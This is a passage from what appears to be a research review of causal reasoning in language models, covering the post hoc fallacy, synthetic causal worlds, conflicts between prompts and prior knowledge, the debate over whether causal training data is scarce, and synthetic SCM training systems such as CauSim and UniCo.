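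Models also tended to conclude that the earlier of two events caused the later one, and larger models did so more often. This is the post hoc fallacy, because one event can follow another without being caused by it. However, the test allowed only three answers: X causes Y, Y causes X, or neither. The order of events rules out "Y causes X" but doesn't show which of the other two is right, and models couldn't answer that they didn't know. In every pair tested, X did cause Y in the hidden graph. Joshi and colleagues reduced the fallacy by adding explicit statements about which events did and did not cause others. The model then usually answered "neither" about pairs that these statements didn't cover, so it had become more cautious but no better at recognising real causes.

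### Training on a world with a known graph

*LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies* tests the conclusions models draw about pairs of events. Understanding a causal system also requires combining many such relations and using them to answer different kinds of question. *Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds*, a 2026 conference paper, tests this by teaching models about an entire invented world.

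The design addresses two problems with earlier tests. When tests ask about real causes, models may answer by recalling facts from pretraining. Tests with invented stories avoid this, but they usually put the stories in the prompt, whereas models acquire most of their knowledge through training. This design instead trains the model on the invented facts.

1. A program generates a causal graph in which every variable is either true or false, with an exact rule for each.
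2. The program turns the world's behaviour into written examples.
3. Researchers fine-tune an LLM on these examples.
4. They test the model on simple predictions, questions about association and questions about interventions.
5. They change the mixture of training examples to find out which abilities depend on which kinds of text.

A made-up world shows how the tasks differ. Suppose that opening a sluice gate makes a mill turn, the mill rings a bell, and the bell wakes a dog. Nothing else normally causes any of these events. Simple prediction means working out whether the mill turns when the gate is open. Association means inferring from the sound of the bell that the gate is open. An intervention would be somebody ringing the bell by hand. The dog still wakes, but hearing the bell is no longer evidence about the gate. A model that had learned only which things go together would infer in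 both cases that the gate was open.

The models learned individual mechanisms. They could also handle changes in how often different situations occurred if training had included some examples of the new conditions. But they struggled to join mechanisms into new chains, handle scenarios with a new structure, and apply what they had learned in one task to another. In the made-up world, a model might learn that the gate drives the mill, the mill rings the bell and the bell wakes the dog, but be unable to predict what opening the gate does to the dog.

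The paper concludes that LLMs learn local causal information without forming an accurate causal model of the whole. This could explain why the evidence on LLMs is mixed. LLMs can score well even if they don't generalise systematically, because their training text is so large and varied that many test questions resemble something in it.

The trouble with causal chains may not be specific to causation. GPT-4 could follow a chain of Quabs and Blaongs when every link was in the prompt, but in the synthetic worlds, the model had to recall the links from training and combine them. Joshi and colleagues mention a similar weakness outside causal reasoning, in which models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to learn that B is A. To find out whether causal chains are especially hard, researchers could train the same models on chains of another relation, such as "is taller than".

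The failure to transfer between tasks is stronger evidence against an internal causal model. Someone who knows the rules of the mill can work out both what the sound of the bell indicates and what ringing it would do. If learning to answer one kind of question doesn't help a language model answer the other, it probably hasn't learned a single set of rules for both.

### Would more experimental data help?

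*Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026) tested whether adding the results of interventions to the training data helps models answer causal questions that observations leave open. It used small models trained from scratch on numerical records from invented structural causal models (SCMs). In each test world, X increased Y, but a hidden confounder made the two correlate negatively. The model saw four records and then had to predict Y after an intervention on X.

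At first, all the records in the prompt were observations. Xun raised the share of interventional examples in training from zero to 100%, but the models didn't get better at predicting the direction of the effect. They predicted larger effects, usually in the wrong direction.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because observations alone can't show the causal direction when there is a hidden confounder. The model has to guess. Xun seems to have chosen only the test worlds for having a misleading correlation. In ordinary worlds, following the correlation may often be the best guess.

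In the main experiment, Xun changed the records in the prompt instead. The table shows the results for 50 worlds. Each row is a separate model, trained only on questions about interventions and with that row's kind of prompt.

| Records in the prompt | Right direction | Little or no effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four observations | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Two observations, two experiments | 18 | 13 | 19 |
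| Four experiments | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The middle row is the most informative because the two experiments contain evidence about the true direction, and the model often contradicted it. Two noisy experiments are less reliable than four, which must account for some of the difference. But when Xun deleted the observations from this model's prompts, without retraining it, the model got the direction right in seven of nine worlds. When the observations were kept and two more experiments were added, it got the direction right in only four of eight. These samples are very small, but they suggest that the model had learned to use experiments and that the observations stopped it from doing so.

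A model with 0.93 billion parameters, about 36 times as large, showed the same contrast. It got the direction wrong in about 32% of worlds with mixed records and 6% with experiments alone. But even with experiments alone, it predicted little or no effect in two thirds of the worlds.

### When a question contradicts what the model believes

Xun's experiment puts two conflicting kinds of evidence in the prompt. More often, the prompt conflicts with what a model has learned in training. This matters for tests of formal causal inference, in which the solver must accept a stated graph even if it is odd or false.

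*LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses short stories to isolate the conflict between what a text says and what a model has learned about the world. In one story, a stressful job makes a woman lose sleep, the lack of sleep makes her unusually cheerful, and her cheerfulness improves her thinking. In this story the job makes her more cheerful, but a model that relies on general knowledge will answer that it doesn't.

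A more realistic test used chains of causes from CauseNet, a collection of causal claims found on the web. The model was asked which links it considered atypical, such as the link from stream bank erosion to higher prices. Its answers about causes it found plausible were then compared with its answers about those it didn't. Every story went from cause to effect. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-4o, a model from 2024. "Written by the model" means an LLM wrote the sentences for a chain, and "taken from the web" means the sentences came from CauseNet.

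| Story | Does it fit the model's beliefs? | Direct answer | Step-by-step answer | Graph first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | Yes | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Written by the model | No | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| Taken from the web | Yes | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Taken from the web | No | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

In the last column, the model drew a causal graph of the whole story, and a program followed the arrows to find the answer. This removed nearly all of the loss. GPT-4o could therefore read the unlikely causes correctly, but it often failed to use them when asked about a particular pair. Some of the loss in direct answers may also come from the distance between events in the chain. CauseNet contains a source for every direct link, so the pairs that seemed atypical were probably further apart, and more distant pairs may be harder to connect regardless of what the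 model learned in training.

Yamin and colleagues found that the order of events in a story has a similar effect. GPT-4o did worse when a story gave effects before their causes, as in "the fundraiser was possible because of the wine tasting". Having the model draw the graph first solved this problem too, but only if a program then worked out the answer. The improvement disappeared when the model was given its own graph along with the story. Graduate students recovered the correct order in over 98% of a sample of 150 stories, so the stories themselves were not confusing.

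Removing familiar content also lowers scores. In *Caliper* (2026), researchers replaced meaningful variable names with placeholders and left the graph and probabilities unchanged. Accuracy fell in 39 of 40 combinations of model and test, including some with models from 2026. The causal parrots argument predicts such a drop, but so does the weaker view that models reason and also use what they know. One of the tests, e-CARE, covers everyday causes and effects, and without the names a person would also have little information to answer from.

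### Which of these failures could more text cure?

More text of the same kind would supply missing facts, and it could also correct the model's reliance on word order if it described the same events in different ways. Ordinary text describes familiar events in different ways, but perhaps not a rare event that appears in a single source. Joshi and colleagues' results with Llama 2 show that making the model larger is no substitute for such text.

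Training on more ordinary text is unlikely to fix over-reliance on prior beliefs. GPT-4o could draw the right graph, so it already had the information it needed. Most writing describes the world as it is, so a model that relies on general knowledge usually predicts the next word well, and more such writing would reinforce that reliance. Training discourages a shortcut only on examples where the shortcut fails, so the remedy would be text in which the premises contradict common knowledge and the answer follows the premises. In Xun's worlds, the equivalent would be many training examples in which experiments and observations disagree.

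Models' difficulty with causal chains suggests a problem with the training objective. Next-word prediction rewards a model for predicting each sentence it reads, which the model can do without working out what separate sentences imply together. A model can learn from one text that A causes B and from another that B causes C, and never connect the two. Writing out every indirect link would help, but indirect links far outnumber direct ones. A chain of 11 variables has 10 direct links and 45 indirect ones.

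A model that recalled the links one at a time and wrote them down might not need those extra examples, because the links would then all be in its context, as they were for GPT-4 with the Quabs. Joshi and colleagues' test did not let Llama 2 do this. If writing out the links fixed the problem, the models' difficulty would be combining separately learned facts of any kind, not just facts about causes.

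## Is causal training data scarce, and is that the obstacle?

Some researchers argue that language models lag in causal reasoning largely because they have too little causal data to learn from. Dai and colleagues call data "a key bottleneck", and Astorga and colleagues make the argument more fully.

1. Models improve greatly on tasks that offer many questions with ground-truth answers, meaning answers known to be correct.
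2. Mathematics and coding offer such questions. Mathematical problems have answer keys and proof-checking software, and a computer can run a program to see whether it passes its tests.
3. Causal questions mostly lack ground-truth answers. Interventions are costly, and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.
4. Models therefore get less useful training in causal reasoning than in mathematics or coding, which is why they are worse at it.

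Astorga and colleagues also mention the size of causal systems and the difficulty of extracting mechanisms from prose. They think models could in principle learn to handle both with enough ground-truth answers, so they treat the lack of answers as the more basic problem. Their abstract calls the data problem "one obstacle", but a later heading calls it "The Core Challenge". The stronger claim is harder to accept because it requires ruling out other explanations.

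The first premise has good support. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers let models solve problems they previously could not. The third premise is harder to assess because "causal data" can mean statements about causes, worked examples of causal inference, or observed outcomes of interventions and counterfactuals, and a model's training data may contain plenty of one kind and very little of another.

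### Statements about causes

Statements about causes are abundant. *Guided Generation of Cause and Effect* (2021) describes CausalBank, a collection of 314 million cause-and-effect pairs from about five terabytes of English web pages. A program found the pairs by searching for phrases such as "because" and "resulted in". In a random sample of 1,000 sentences, 95% expressed a meaningful causal relation. The web pages must contain many more causal statements, since the program missed explanations that ran over several sentences or used none of its phrases.

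*UniCausal* (2022) objects that collections like this have little variety of wording and do little to train models to reason. But the repetitive wording comes largely from how the program selected sentences, and language models are trained on whole web pages.

Particular causal relations can still be rare in training text, and models do worse on rare ones. In *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024) studied two small open models, OLMo and BLOOM, whose training text is public. They counted how often each relation appeared in the text and asked the models whether X causes Y and whether Y causes X. "Smoking causes lung cancer" appeared 13,652 times in OLMo's training text, and "lung cancer causes smoking" 99 times.

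Both models were generally more accurate on relations that appeared more often. The correlation between frequency and OLMo's accuracy was 0.85 on a set of expert-drawn causal graphs, but only 0.50 and 0.38 on two larger collections of causal relations. Rank correlations, which compare only the order of the values, were 0.87 and 0.95 on those two collections, so accuracy rose fairly steadily with frequency, though not in proportion to it. All these figures probably overstate the relationship, because Feng and colleagues grouped relations by frequency and correlated the group averages, which hides the variation within each group.

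How well known a fact is could also confound the correlation. People often write "smoking causes lung cancer", but they also explain the link in textbooks, health warnings and news reports. A model might learn from those explanations, and the count of that short sentence would then only indicate how widely people discuss the subject.

To isolate the effect of frequency, Feng and colleagues invented 100 causal relations between things with names such as "blaonge" and "goloneke", inserted statements of them into ordinary documents up to 1,000 times each, and trained OLMo on the documents. Accuracy again rose with frequency, and fame can't explain the result because the relations were made up. In further runs, they kept each correct statement at 1,000 appearances and added reversed or negated versions, which made the model less confident of the correct ones.

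Models' answers also depend on context, not only on which statement is most frequent. Feng and colleagues also asked about well-established causal relations after describing a situation that made the effect less likely. For example, they described light rain in a city with good drains before asking whether rain causes flooding. On one collection of relations, GPT-4o answered "yes" 98% of the time without such a description and 60% with one.

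A shortage of causal statements in training data can explain gaps in models' causal knowledge about obscure subjects, but not their failures on tests such as Corr2Cause, where the variables are letters and causal knowledge doesn't help.

### How rare are causes in image captions?

Causal language is much rarer in the data for models that combine images with text. Weng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *What's Missing in Vision-Language Models?*, searched about 5.2 million captions from LAION-400M, a large collection of images from the web, for terms such as "because" and "lead to". The terms appeared in 4,026 captions (0.08%). In MSCOCO, a smaller collection, they appeared in 53 of 415,795 captions (0.01%). The researchers also checked two sets of test questions about images. In one set, 1,962 of the 214,354 questions (0.9%) involved causes, and in the other, 35% did.

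Weng and colleagues argue that this scarcity explains why such models often cannot tell whether rain caused a woman to hold an umbrella or the other way round. Most of the models they tested scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, while people scored 98% or more.

These counts show little about ordinary text. Captions usually describe what is visible, and their writers seldom have a reason to explain it. A keyword search also misses implied causes, as in "a woman sheltering from the rain". The test question counts reflect what the designers chose to ask, which is why the two sets differ so much. Language models also learn from books, articles and discussions, where people often explain things.

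Even for image models, a shortage of causal training data may be only part of the explanation. Weng and colleagues fine-tuned one model on captions made from 4,891 "why" questions, pairing each correct caption with one that reversed cause and effect. The model's accuracy rose from 51% to 61% on new questions from the same source and from 51% to 57% on questions from a different source, but both results were still far below the human scores. A larger training set might have helped more.

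### Worked examples of causal inference

A worked example of causal inference gives a causal graph and some probabilities, shows which calculation answers the question, and carries it out. Such examples appear in textbooks and lecture notes, but they must be far rarer than sentences containing "because". The evidence for this is indirect, since none of the studies discussed here counts worked examples in a model's training text.

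The training sets researchers have built for this purpose are fairly small. Dai and colleagues list three earlier ones, with 7,000, 9,290 and 25,368 questions, including test questions. Their own has 79,924. They also criticise earlier sets for covering few kinds of question.

One objection to the scarcity argument is that formal causal questions have computable answers, so a program can generate as many examples as anyone wants. In the hospital example, it could change the numbers, the graph and the story, and compute a new answer each time. It could also include questions whose correct answer is "the data can't settle this", because Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, worked out exactly when information from lower levels of the ladder is enough to answer a causal question about a given graph.

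Counterfactuals are no harder to generate this way. When a question states all the rules, we can calculate whether the alarm would have sounded if nobody had pressed the button, even though we can't observe this for a real alarm.

Astorga and colleagues agree, and they get their own answers by running SCMs as programs. Their third premise therefore doesn't apply to the questions they use for training and testing, because the cost of real interventions is irrelevant when the question supplies a complete causal model. The answers to formal examples aren't hard to obtain, so if such examples are scarce, it is because few people have produced them.

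Such a shortage could still hold models back, since training on generated examples does raise scores. But the shortage would be temporary, so Astorga and colleagues' phrase "inherently scarce" would not fit.

### Outcomes of interventions and counterfactuals

Of the kinds of causal data, only observed outcomes are inherently scarce, at least for questions about people and societies. Trials are expensive and sometimes unethical, and a trial of one drug gives no direct evidence about another. Counterfactual outcomes cannot be observed at all.

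Coding is a partial exception to the scarcity of causal data. A programmer can change only one line of a program and run it again, which is an intervention. If the second run uses the same inputs and random numbers, it also shows what would have happened in the original run had that line been different. Models that learn by writing and testing code therefore see the outcomes of many interventions, so the contrast between coding and causal reasoning is less sharp than the scarcity argument implies.

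More outcomes would not be enough by themselves, either. In an interview with Dana Mackenzie (2023), *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Pearl places reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths" of the ladder because it trains machines on the results of their own actions. But he says such a machine can't combine separate interventions. This is a real problem in medicine, where separate trials of two drugs don't show what happens to patients who take both. To predict that, we need a causal model of how the drugs work.

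People have never observed a counterfactual outcome either, yet they outscore models on tests such as METER, so the lack of such observations can't by itself explain why models do worse. However, people can act and see what happens, which gives them an advantage over a model that only reads.

### What the causal hierarchy theorem rules out

Another argument that text-trained models lack the necessary data is more theoretical. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl wrote that answering a question at one level of the ladder requires information from that level or a higher one. Bareinboim and colleagues' causal hierarchy theorem is a precise version of this claim. If language models learn only associations, the theorem might seem to show that they can't answer questions about interventions or counterfactuals.

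A simplified version of one of their examples shows how the theorem works. A hospital treats half of its patients with a drug. Half of the treated patients recover, and so do half of the untreated ones. Here are three possible explanations.

| | If everyone took the drug | If nobody took it | Effect on individual patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 50% recover | 50% recover | None |
| World B | 75% recover | 50% recover | Saves every patient who now dies untreated |
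| World C | 50% recover | 50% recover | Saves half of the patients and kills the other half |

The hospital's records would be the same in all three worlds. In World B, the drug would save a quarter of all patients, but the doctors never give it to those patients, so the benefit would show up in a randomised trial but not in the records.

A trial could not distinguish World A from World C, because half of the patients in each arm would recover in either world. The trial therefore cannot show whether a patient who took the drug and died would have lived without it. That patient would have died anyway in World A but would have lived in World C.

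The theorem states that this situation is typical. For any SCM, another produces the same associations but predicts different effects for some intervention. One way to construct it is to attribute every correlation to a single hidden common cause. For almost any SCM, another predicts the same effects for every intervention but a different outcome for some counterfactual. The exceptions include very simple systems, such as one in which Y always copies X.

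*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures how much information about interventions is missing from observational data. In the family of structural causal models it studies, the missing information can grow with the square of the number of variables, even when the observational data is unlimited. The number of possible arrows in a causal graph grows at the same rate. For example, 100 variables form 4,950 pairs that might have an arrow between them. Discovering the arrows by experiment would take a lot of work, but a document could easily list them.

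The theorem therefore doesn't show that text-trained models must fail. It concerns data without further assumptions, and formal test questions usually supply those assumptions as a causal graph. The theorem also applies to every reasoner, so a statistician with only the hospital's records couldn't tell World A from World B either. Applying the theorem to language models in particular requires assuming that their training text contains only associations.

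### Text also describes experiments

Pearl no longer makes that assumption. He said in the 2023 interview that he had overlooked the causal information in training text, and he concluded that the ladder's restrictions no longer hold for language models.

Pearl had tested ChatGPT on a story in which a captain signals to two riflemen, who both shoot a prisoner. He asked whether the prisoner would have lived if the first rifleman had held his fire. After some prompting, ChatGPT explained that the second rifleman's shot would still have killed him. Pearl gave this answer an A+, but he thought ChatGPT had no causal model and would need prompting from scratch for another problem with the same structure. That criticism no longer holds up well, at least for small formal problems, because newer models that reason before answering do very well on CLadder's counterfactual questions with exact rules,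 which are set in many different stories.

A commenter in *at 87 pearl is still able to change his mind*, an online discussion of the interview, suggests that models can learn causality from text that records what people knew, what they decided and what happened next. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested a similar idea in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They distinguish passive data, which the learner didn't produce, from observational data, which contains no interventions. A report of an experiment is passive data for its readers, but it isn't observational data because it describes an intervention.

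In the main experiment, an AI agent learned by imitating an expert. Each episode had a new causal graph with five variables, A to E. The expert changed each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible. In the training episodes, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the test episodes, D was an important cause of E, and the agent had to run its own experiments to discover this.

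The agent came close to the best possible result. Its choices matched the expert's strategy more closely than they matched several simpler ones, such as relying on correlations or repeating the action that had produced the highest value. It had therefore learned a way of finding causes that worked for a causal link it had never seen. It needed to experiment during the test, because observing the variables was not enough.

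Explanations helped agents with harder problems. In one experiment, agents received a reward for picking an object that differed from the others in colour, shape and texture at once, so the rewards didn't show which feature mattered. Explanations supplied this missing causal information, and agents that also learned to predict explanations about shape later chose objects by shape when the features were separated.

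Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. They gave it four examples of experiments in which the important feature was, for instance, colour or shape, then a new problem in which the important feature was texture. Chinchilla could solve such problems only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

These results are strong evidence that passive training can teach more than associations, but they don't show that ordinary text contains enough of the right material. The agent had an unlimited supply of demonstrations, each by an expert who tested every relevant variable. Articles and books often report only the conclusion of an experiment, or leave out the attempts that failed. The results also come from small, simple systems, and the agent never had to answer a counterfactual question.

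### Does skill in mathematics and coding carry over?

If training in mathematics also improved causal reasoning, a shortage of causal examples would matter much less. *AceReason-Nemotron* reports similar transfer to coding, where reinforcement learning on mathematics alone significantly improved performance. Formal causal inference is mostly probability and logic, so it ought to benefit too.

Newer models succeed on CLadder and with the measured confounders in Leban and colleagues' test, which is consistent with this. But AI companies seldom publish their training data, which may include exercises in causal inference, so we can't tell how much of this ability carried over from other subjects.

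Other results suggest that the transfer is incomplete. Astorga and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 SCMs written as Python programs and asked about interventions and counterfactuals. It answered 44.7% of the questions correctly when the variables had meaningless four-letter names and 60.9% when they were medical. These scores look very low for a model that writes software well, partly because the model had to give the value of every variable in the system, not just the one of interest. If its mistakes were independent, a model that got each value right 85% of the time would get only about 45% of the complete answers right across systems of one to ten variables.

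To work out the effect of an intervention in this test, a model has to trace what an altered program does, which is a coding skill. If GPT-5.5 makes mistakes there, a shortage of causal examples is not the most natural explanation, because code is among the most common kinds of data in its training.

Dai and colleagues' results allow a comparison of causal questions with non-causal ones about similar graphs. The table shows accuracy on questions with numerical answers, averaged over the question types at each level of the ladder. None of these models had received Dai and colleagues' causal training.

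| Model | Association | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 58% | 52% | 39% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 46% | 39% | 30% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41% | 33% | 26% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35% | 25% | 17% |

All four models do badly on association questions, which require only ordinary probability and no causal inference. GPT-5.4-mini gets 42% of them wrong, which is more than two thirds of its 61% error rate on counterfactual questions. Accuracy falls at each step up the ladder, as we would expect if causal questions were especially difficult, but the drop may also have other causes. Counterfactual questions usually take more steps, and Dai and colleagues removed many of the easy ones.

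These models are small or medium-sized, and the strongest models might do much better. Still, the comparison suggests that lack of practice with long probability calculations limits these models at least as much as lack of practice with causal questions.

### What would show that scarcity is the core obstacle?

If models improved at causal reasoning after causal training, that would not be enough to show that a shortage of causal data caused the weakness. The training might have helped by teaching them to calculate more carefully, read long questions or recognise the format of a test.

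A better experiment would take two copies of a model already strong in mathematics and coding, then train one on causal problems and the other on the same number of non-causal problems with similar length, wording and arithmetic. If the scarcity argument is right, the first copy should improve much more on causal questions and answer them almost as well as matched non-causal questions. If both copies improved equally on causal questions, the model would have lacked practice in general rather than causal data.

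The experiment would also have to separate the three kinds of data. Some copies of the model could train on additional statements about causes, others on worked examples, and others on the results of interventions in simulated systems. The first group could follow Feng and colleagues, who varied the number of statements about invented relations so that the subject stayed unfamiliar. Improvement from worked examples alone would not support the claim that models need more observed outcomes.

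The test questions must come from a different source than the training data, and they must not reward shortcuts. Wang and colleagues guarded against shortcuts in CausalFlip by pairing questions that have opposite answers. Without these precautions, a model could appear to benefit from causal data when it had only learned the patterns of one question generator.

Researchers should also check how much models improve without new training. Li and colleagues recommend targeted training for the weaknesses they found with METER, but some failures on other tests largely disappear when the procedure changes. This happened when a program followed the arrows of a graph that GPT-4o had drawn, and when the models in Okumura's business scenarios were reminded to think about causes. In such cases, the model already had most of the ability it needed, so a shortage of causal data can at most explain why it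 didn't use that ability unprompted.

The most direct test would be to remove causal material from the training data instead of adding it. Researchers could train two models from scratch on the same text, but replace the worked examples of causal inference with other mathematics in one version. If the two models did equally well on formal causal questions, a shortage of those examples would not explain why current models struggle with them. If the model trained without the examples did much worse, and adding more to the other model's training kept improving it, that would be the evidence needed to show that scarce data limits formal causal inference. Questions about real patients or economies would need a separate test, because no training set can include counterfactual outcomes that nobody observed.

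## How are synthetic causal training data made, and what do they improve?

To make synthetic causal data, a program generates questions from invented structural causal models (SCMs) and computes the answers. Two systems from May 2026, CauSim and UniCo, train language models on such data. *Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) describes CauSim, and the paper by Dai and colleagues that reported faults in CLadder also describes UniCo.

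### A causal model in five lines of code

For example, a cellar might have a pump that turns on automatically in heavy rain, provided its switch works. The cellar floods if it rains heavily while the pump is off, or if a pipe bursts. This Python function is a structural causal model (SCM) of the cellar.

```python
def cellar(heavy, works, burst, do={}):
    rain = do.get("rain", heavy)
    pump = do.get("pump", rain and works)
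    flood = do.get("flood", (rain and not pump) or burst)
    return rain, pump, flood
```

The variables are `rain` (true if the rain is heavy), `pump` and `flood`. The background factors are `heavy`, `works` and `burst`. Each variable follows its ordinary rule unless an intervention in `do` sets its value.

An intervention question can state the background factors, as in "It is raining heavily, the switch works and no pipe has burst. What happens if somebody turns the pump off?" Running `cellar(True, True, False, {"pump": False})` returns `(True, False, True)`, which means the rain is still heavy, the pump is off and the cellar floods.

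A counterfactual question is about what would have happened if one condition had been different. For example, if it rained heavily, the pump ran and the cellar flooded, would the cellar still have flooded in light rain? The program tries all eight combinations of the background factors and finds only one that produces these events, in which the switch works and a pipe has burst. It keeps those factors fixed, sets `rain` to false and runs the function again. The cellar still floods because of the burst pipe.

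Restating the question in prose, as in this example, doesn't change the answer: "Our cellar has a pump that comes on in heavy rain if its switch works. The cellar floods if the pump is off in heavy rain, or if a pipe bursts. Last night it rained hard, the pump ran and the cellar flooded anyway. Would it have stayed dry if the rain had been light?" The answer is still no. Replacing words with invented ones or changing a rule makes it a new question.

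Some counterfactual questions have more than one possible answer. Suppose the rain was light, the pump was off and the cellar stayed dry. Would the cellar have flooded in heavy rain? We can't tell, because the pump would have been off in light rain whether or not its switch worked. CauSim's scoring accepts any outcome compatible with the evidence, so either "yes" or "no" would count as correct. *Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) is stricter and scores a model against the full set of possible answers. The difference matters little for CauSim's main results, because the questions used for them have only one possible outcome.

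Vashishtha and colleagues also point out that many supposed counterfactual questions state all the background factors. If the question about last night's flood had mentioned the burst pipe, there would have been nothing to infer, and the question would have been about an intervention. When they hid a value that a program depended on, the accuracy of strong models from 2025, such as o4-mini, fell by 25 to 40%.

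### How CauSim builds larger models

In most of CauSim's experiments, GPT-5 wrote the SCMs. It started with one variable and added the rest one at a time.

1. GPT-5 reads a summary of the current SCM and proposes a new variable, with its direct causes and effects.
2. It writes a rule for the new variable and rewrites the rules of any variables that the new one affects.
3. A program checks that the graph has no cycles, that all the variables are connected and that the code runs. If a check fails, GPT-5 tries again.

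Writing a large SCM all at once is much less reliable. When Astorga and colleagues asked for 20 connected variables in a single prompt, GPT-5 succeeded in 50 of 100 attempts and a Qwen model in five. GPT-5's failures mostly had the wrong number of variables, while Qwen's mostly left some variables unconnected.

The training questions came from SCMs with two to eight variables and meaningless names. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, tried to answer them, and a program ran each SCM to check the answers. Astorga and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on its own solutions with correct final answers. The program didn't check the reasoning, so solutions with faulty reasoning could also become training data.

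The table shows accuracy on new SCMs written as code, with one to ten variables. None of the language models had trained on the medical SCMs.

| Model | Nonsense words | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, before training | 14.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, after training | 39.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, without causal training | 22.5% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, without causal training | 25.8% | 39.6% |
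| GPT-5.5 | 44.7% | 60.9% |

Training clearly helped, and about half of the gain carried over to medical SCMs. But Qwen3-4B, a newer and slightly larger model, did better on the medical questions without any causal training. The same procedure worked on Llama 3.2 3B, a model from another family, raising its score on nonsense words from 10.6% to 40.6%.

Astorga and colleagues didn't hold the models' settings constant in the comparison with GPT-5.5, and they don't state how much reasoning GPT-5.5 did before answering. The amount of reasoning made a large difference to its score on CLadder. The table therefore doesn't show that a small trained model nearly matches GPT-5.5's best performance on nonsense words, or that GPT-5.5 would fail most of these questions if it had time to work through them.

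Some of the questions hardly test causal reasoning. In an SCM with one variable, the intervention has to set the variable the question asks about, so the question already contains the answer. When such questions described medical SCMs in prose, Qwen2.5-3B got 69% of them wrong before training and 47% wrong afterwards. Part of the improvement must therefore come from the model getting better at following the stated rules and giving the answer in the required format.

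A larger SCM doesn't guarantee a harder causal question either. In a five-variable example from Astorga and colleagues, the intervention changes only the variable it sets. A model could copy that value and get the others by running the program without the intervention.

### Difficulty, quantity and source

The most successful schedule began with questions about two-variable SCMs. The model was trained on its correct solutions, and the improved model then repeated the process with four, six and finally eight variables. This worked better than using only two-variable or only eight-variable SCMs, with 64,800 questions in each case.

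It also worked better than having the untrained model attempt every question at the start and then training it on the correct solutions from easiest to hardest. Both methods went from easy to hard, so the order alone can't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that a model that has already improved solves more of the hard questions, giving it more correct solutions to learn from.

Accuracy also rose as Astorga and colleagues increased the number of questions of each type from 5 to 135 for every version of an SCM, and it showed no sign of levelling off.

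Models can also learn from SCMs they write themselves. Averaged over SCMs of all ten sizes, Qwen2.5-7B scored 29% before training, 35% after training on its own SCMs and 36% after training on GPT-5's. A weak model can write useful training material because running the code gives the correct answer no matter which model wrote it. But this was a single round of training, and Astorga and colleagues acknowledge that a model that kept writing similar SCMs would eventually have little left to learn from them.

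An ordinary program can also generate SCMs, but the two that Astorga and colleagues tried were less useful than a language model. Each program applied one logical rule throughout, either "or" or "exclusive or". Before training, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 10.8% on counterfactual questions from four outside sources. Its average rose to 18.2% after training on SCMs written by a language model, but only to 11.2% and 12.0% after training on those from the two programs. Most of this difference comes from a single medical network called ASIA. A program with more varied rules might have done much better.

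### From code to prose and back

Training on code can improve answers to questions in prose. Astorga and colleagues tested this with medical SCMs described in words. The table shows averages over all ten sizes.

| Training of Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy on medical prose |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Nonsense words in prose | 19% |
| Nonsense words in code | 31% |
| Nonsense words in code, then in prose | 34% |

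Training on code helped the model answer prose questions more than training on prose did. The untrained model solved about 15% of the nonsense-word questions in either form, so it didn't start with more correct solutions in code. The model in the last row was trained on twice as many questions as the others, which could explain its small advantage.

However, this prose is very close to code and unlike the way a newspaper would explain immunity. One rule reads: if the vaccination history "equals 'none', return 'naive'". A more demanding test used word problems that left some quantities unstated, such as how many pieces of bread a café uses in each sandwich. Training on code raised accuracy on these problems only from 13.8% to 19.4%.

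Vashishtha and colleagues also trained models on counterfactual questions in code and tested them on word problems with a hidden quantity, such as an unseen service fee. Gains from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a stronger model's solutions did not carry over to the word problems, but gains from reinforcement learning did. CauSim's fine-tuning used the model's own solutions, so the two results don't directly conflict.

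UniCo presents each numerical question in symbols, code and prose. The symbolic form lists the arrows of the causal graph and the probabilities. The code form is a Python program that draws random values and lets an input overwrite the treatment variable. For the prose form, language models turn the variables into events in a story based on a news article or another text. In one example, a dispute between Church and government in Argentina affects whether a bishop repeats his controversial remarks, and both affect whether he keeps his post as military chaplain.

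The form of a question makes a large difference to untrained models' accuracy. Dai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B correctly answered 35.4% of the symbolic questions, 16.1% of those in code and 19.8% of those in prose. But only the symbolic set includes yes/no questions about graphs, which are easier. Without them, the model's symbolic score would be about 28%, so the change in form explains only part of the published gap.

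To measure how well training on one form of question carries over to the others, Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 5,000 questions in one form at a time. Accuracy rose by an average of 20.4 points on the form used in training and 7.6 points on the other two. Training on the same number of questions, mixed across forms and levels of the ladder, raised accuracy by an average of 23.7 points.

### UniCo's eighteen types of question

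UniCo has 18 types of question, six for each level of the ladder of causation. Five types require a yes/no judgement about a graph, such as whether a set of variables is valid for backdoor adjustment, and the other 13 require a number. Each graph has three to ten binary variables, and a program computes the answers exactly.

The training set contains 66,603 questions. To obtain worked solutions, Dai and colleagues had three larger open models each attempt every question twice, then chose one of the correct solutions. If all six attempts failed, they used an incorrect one, so some training examples are wrong.

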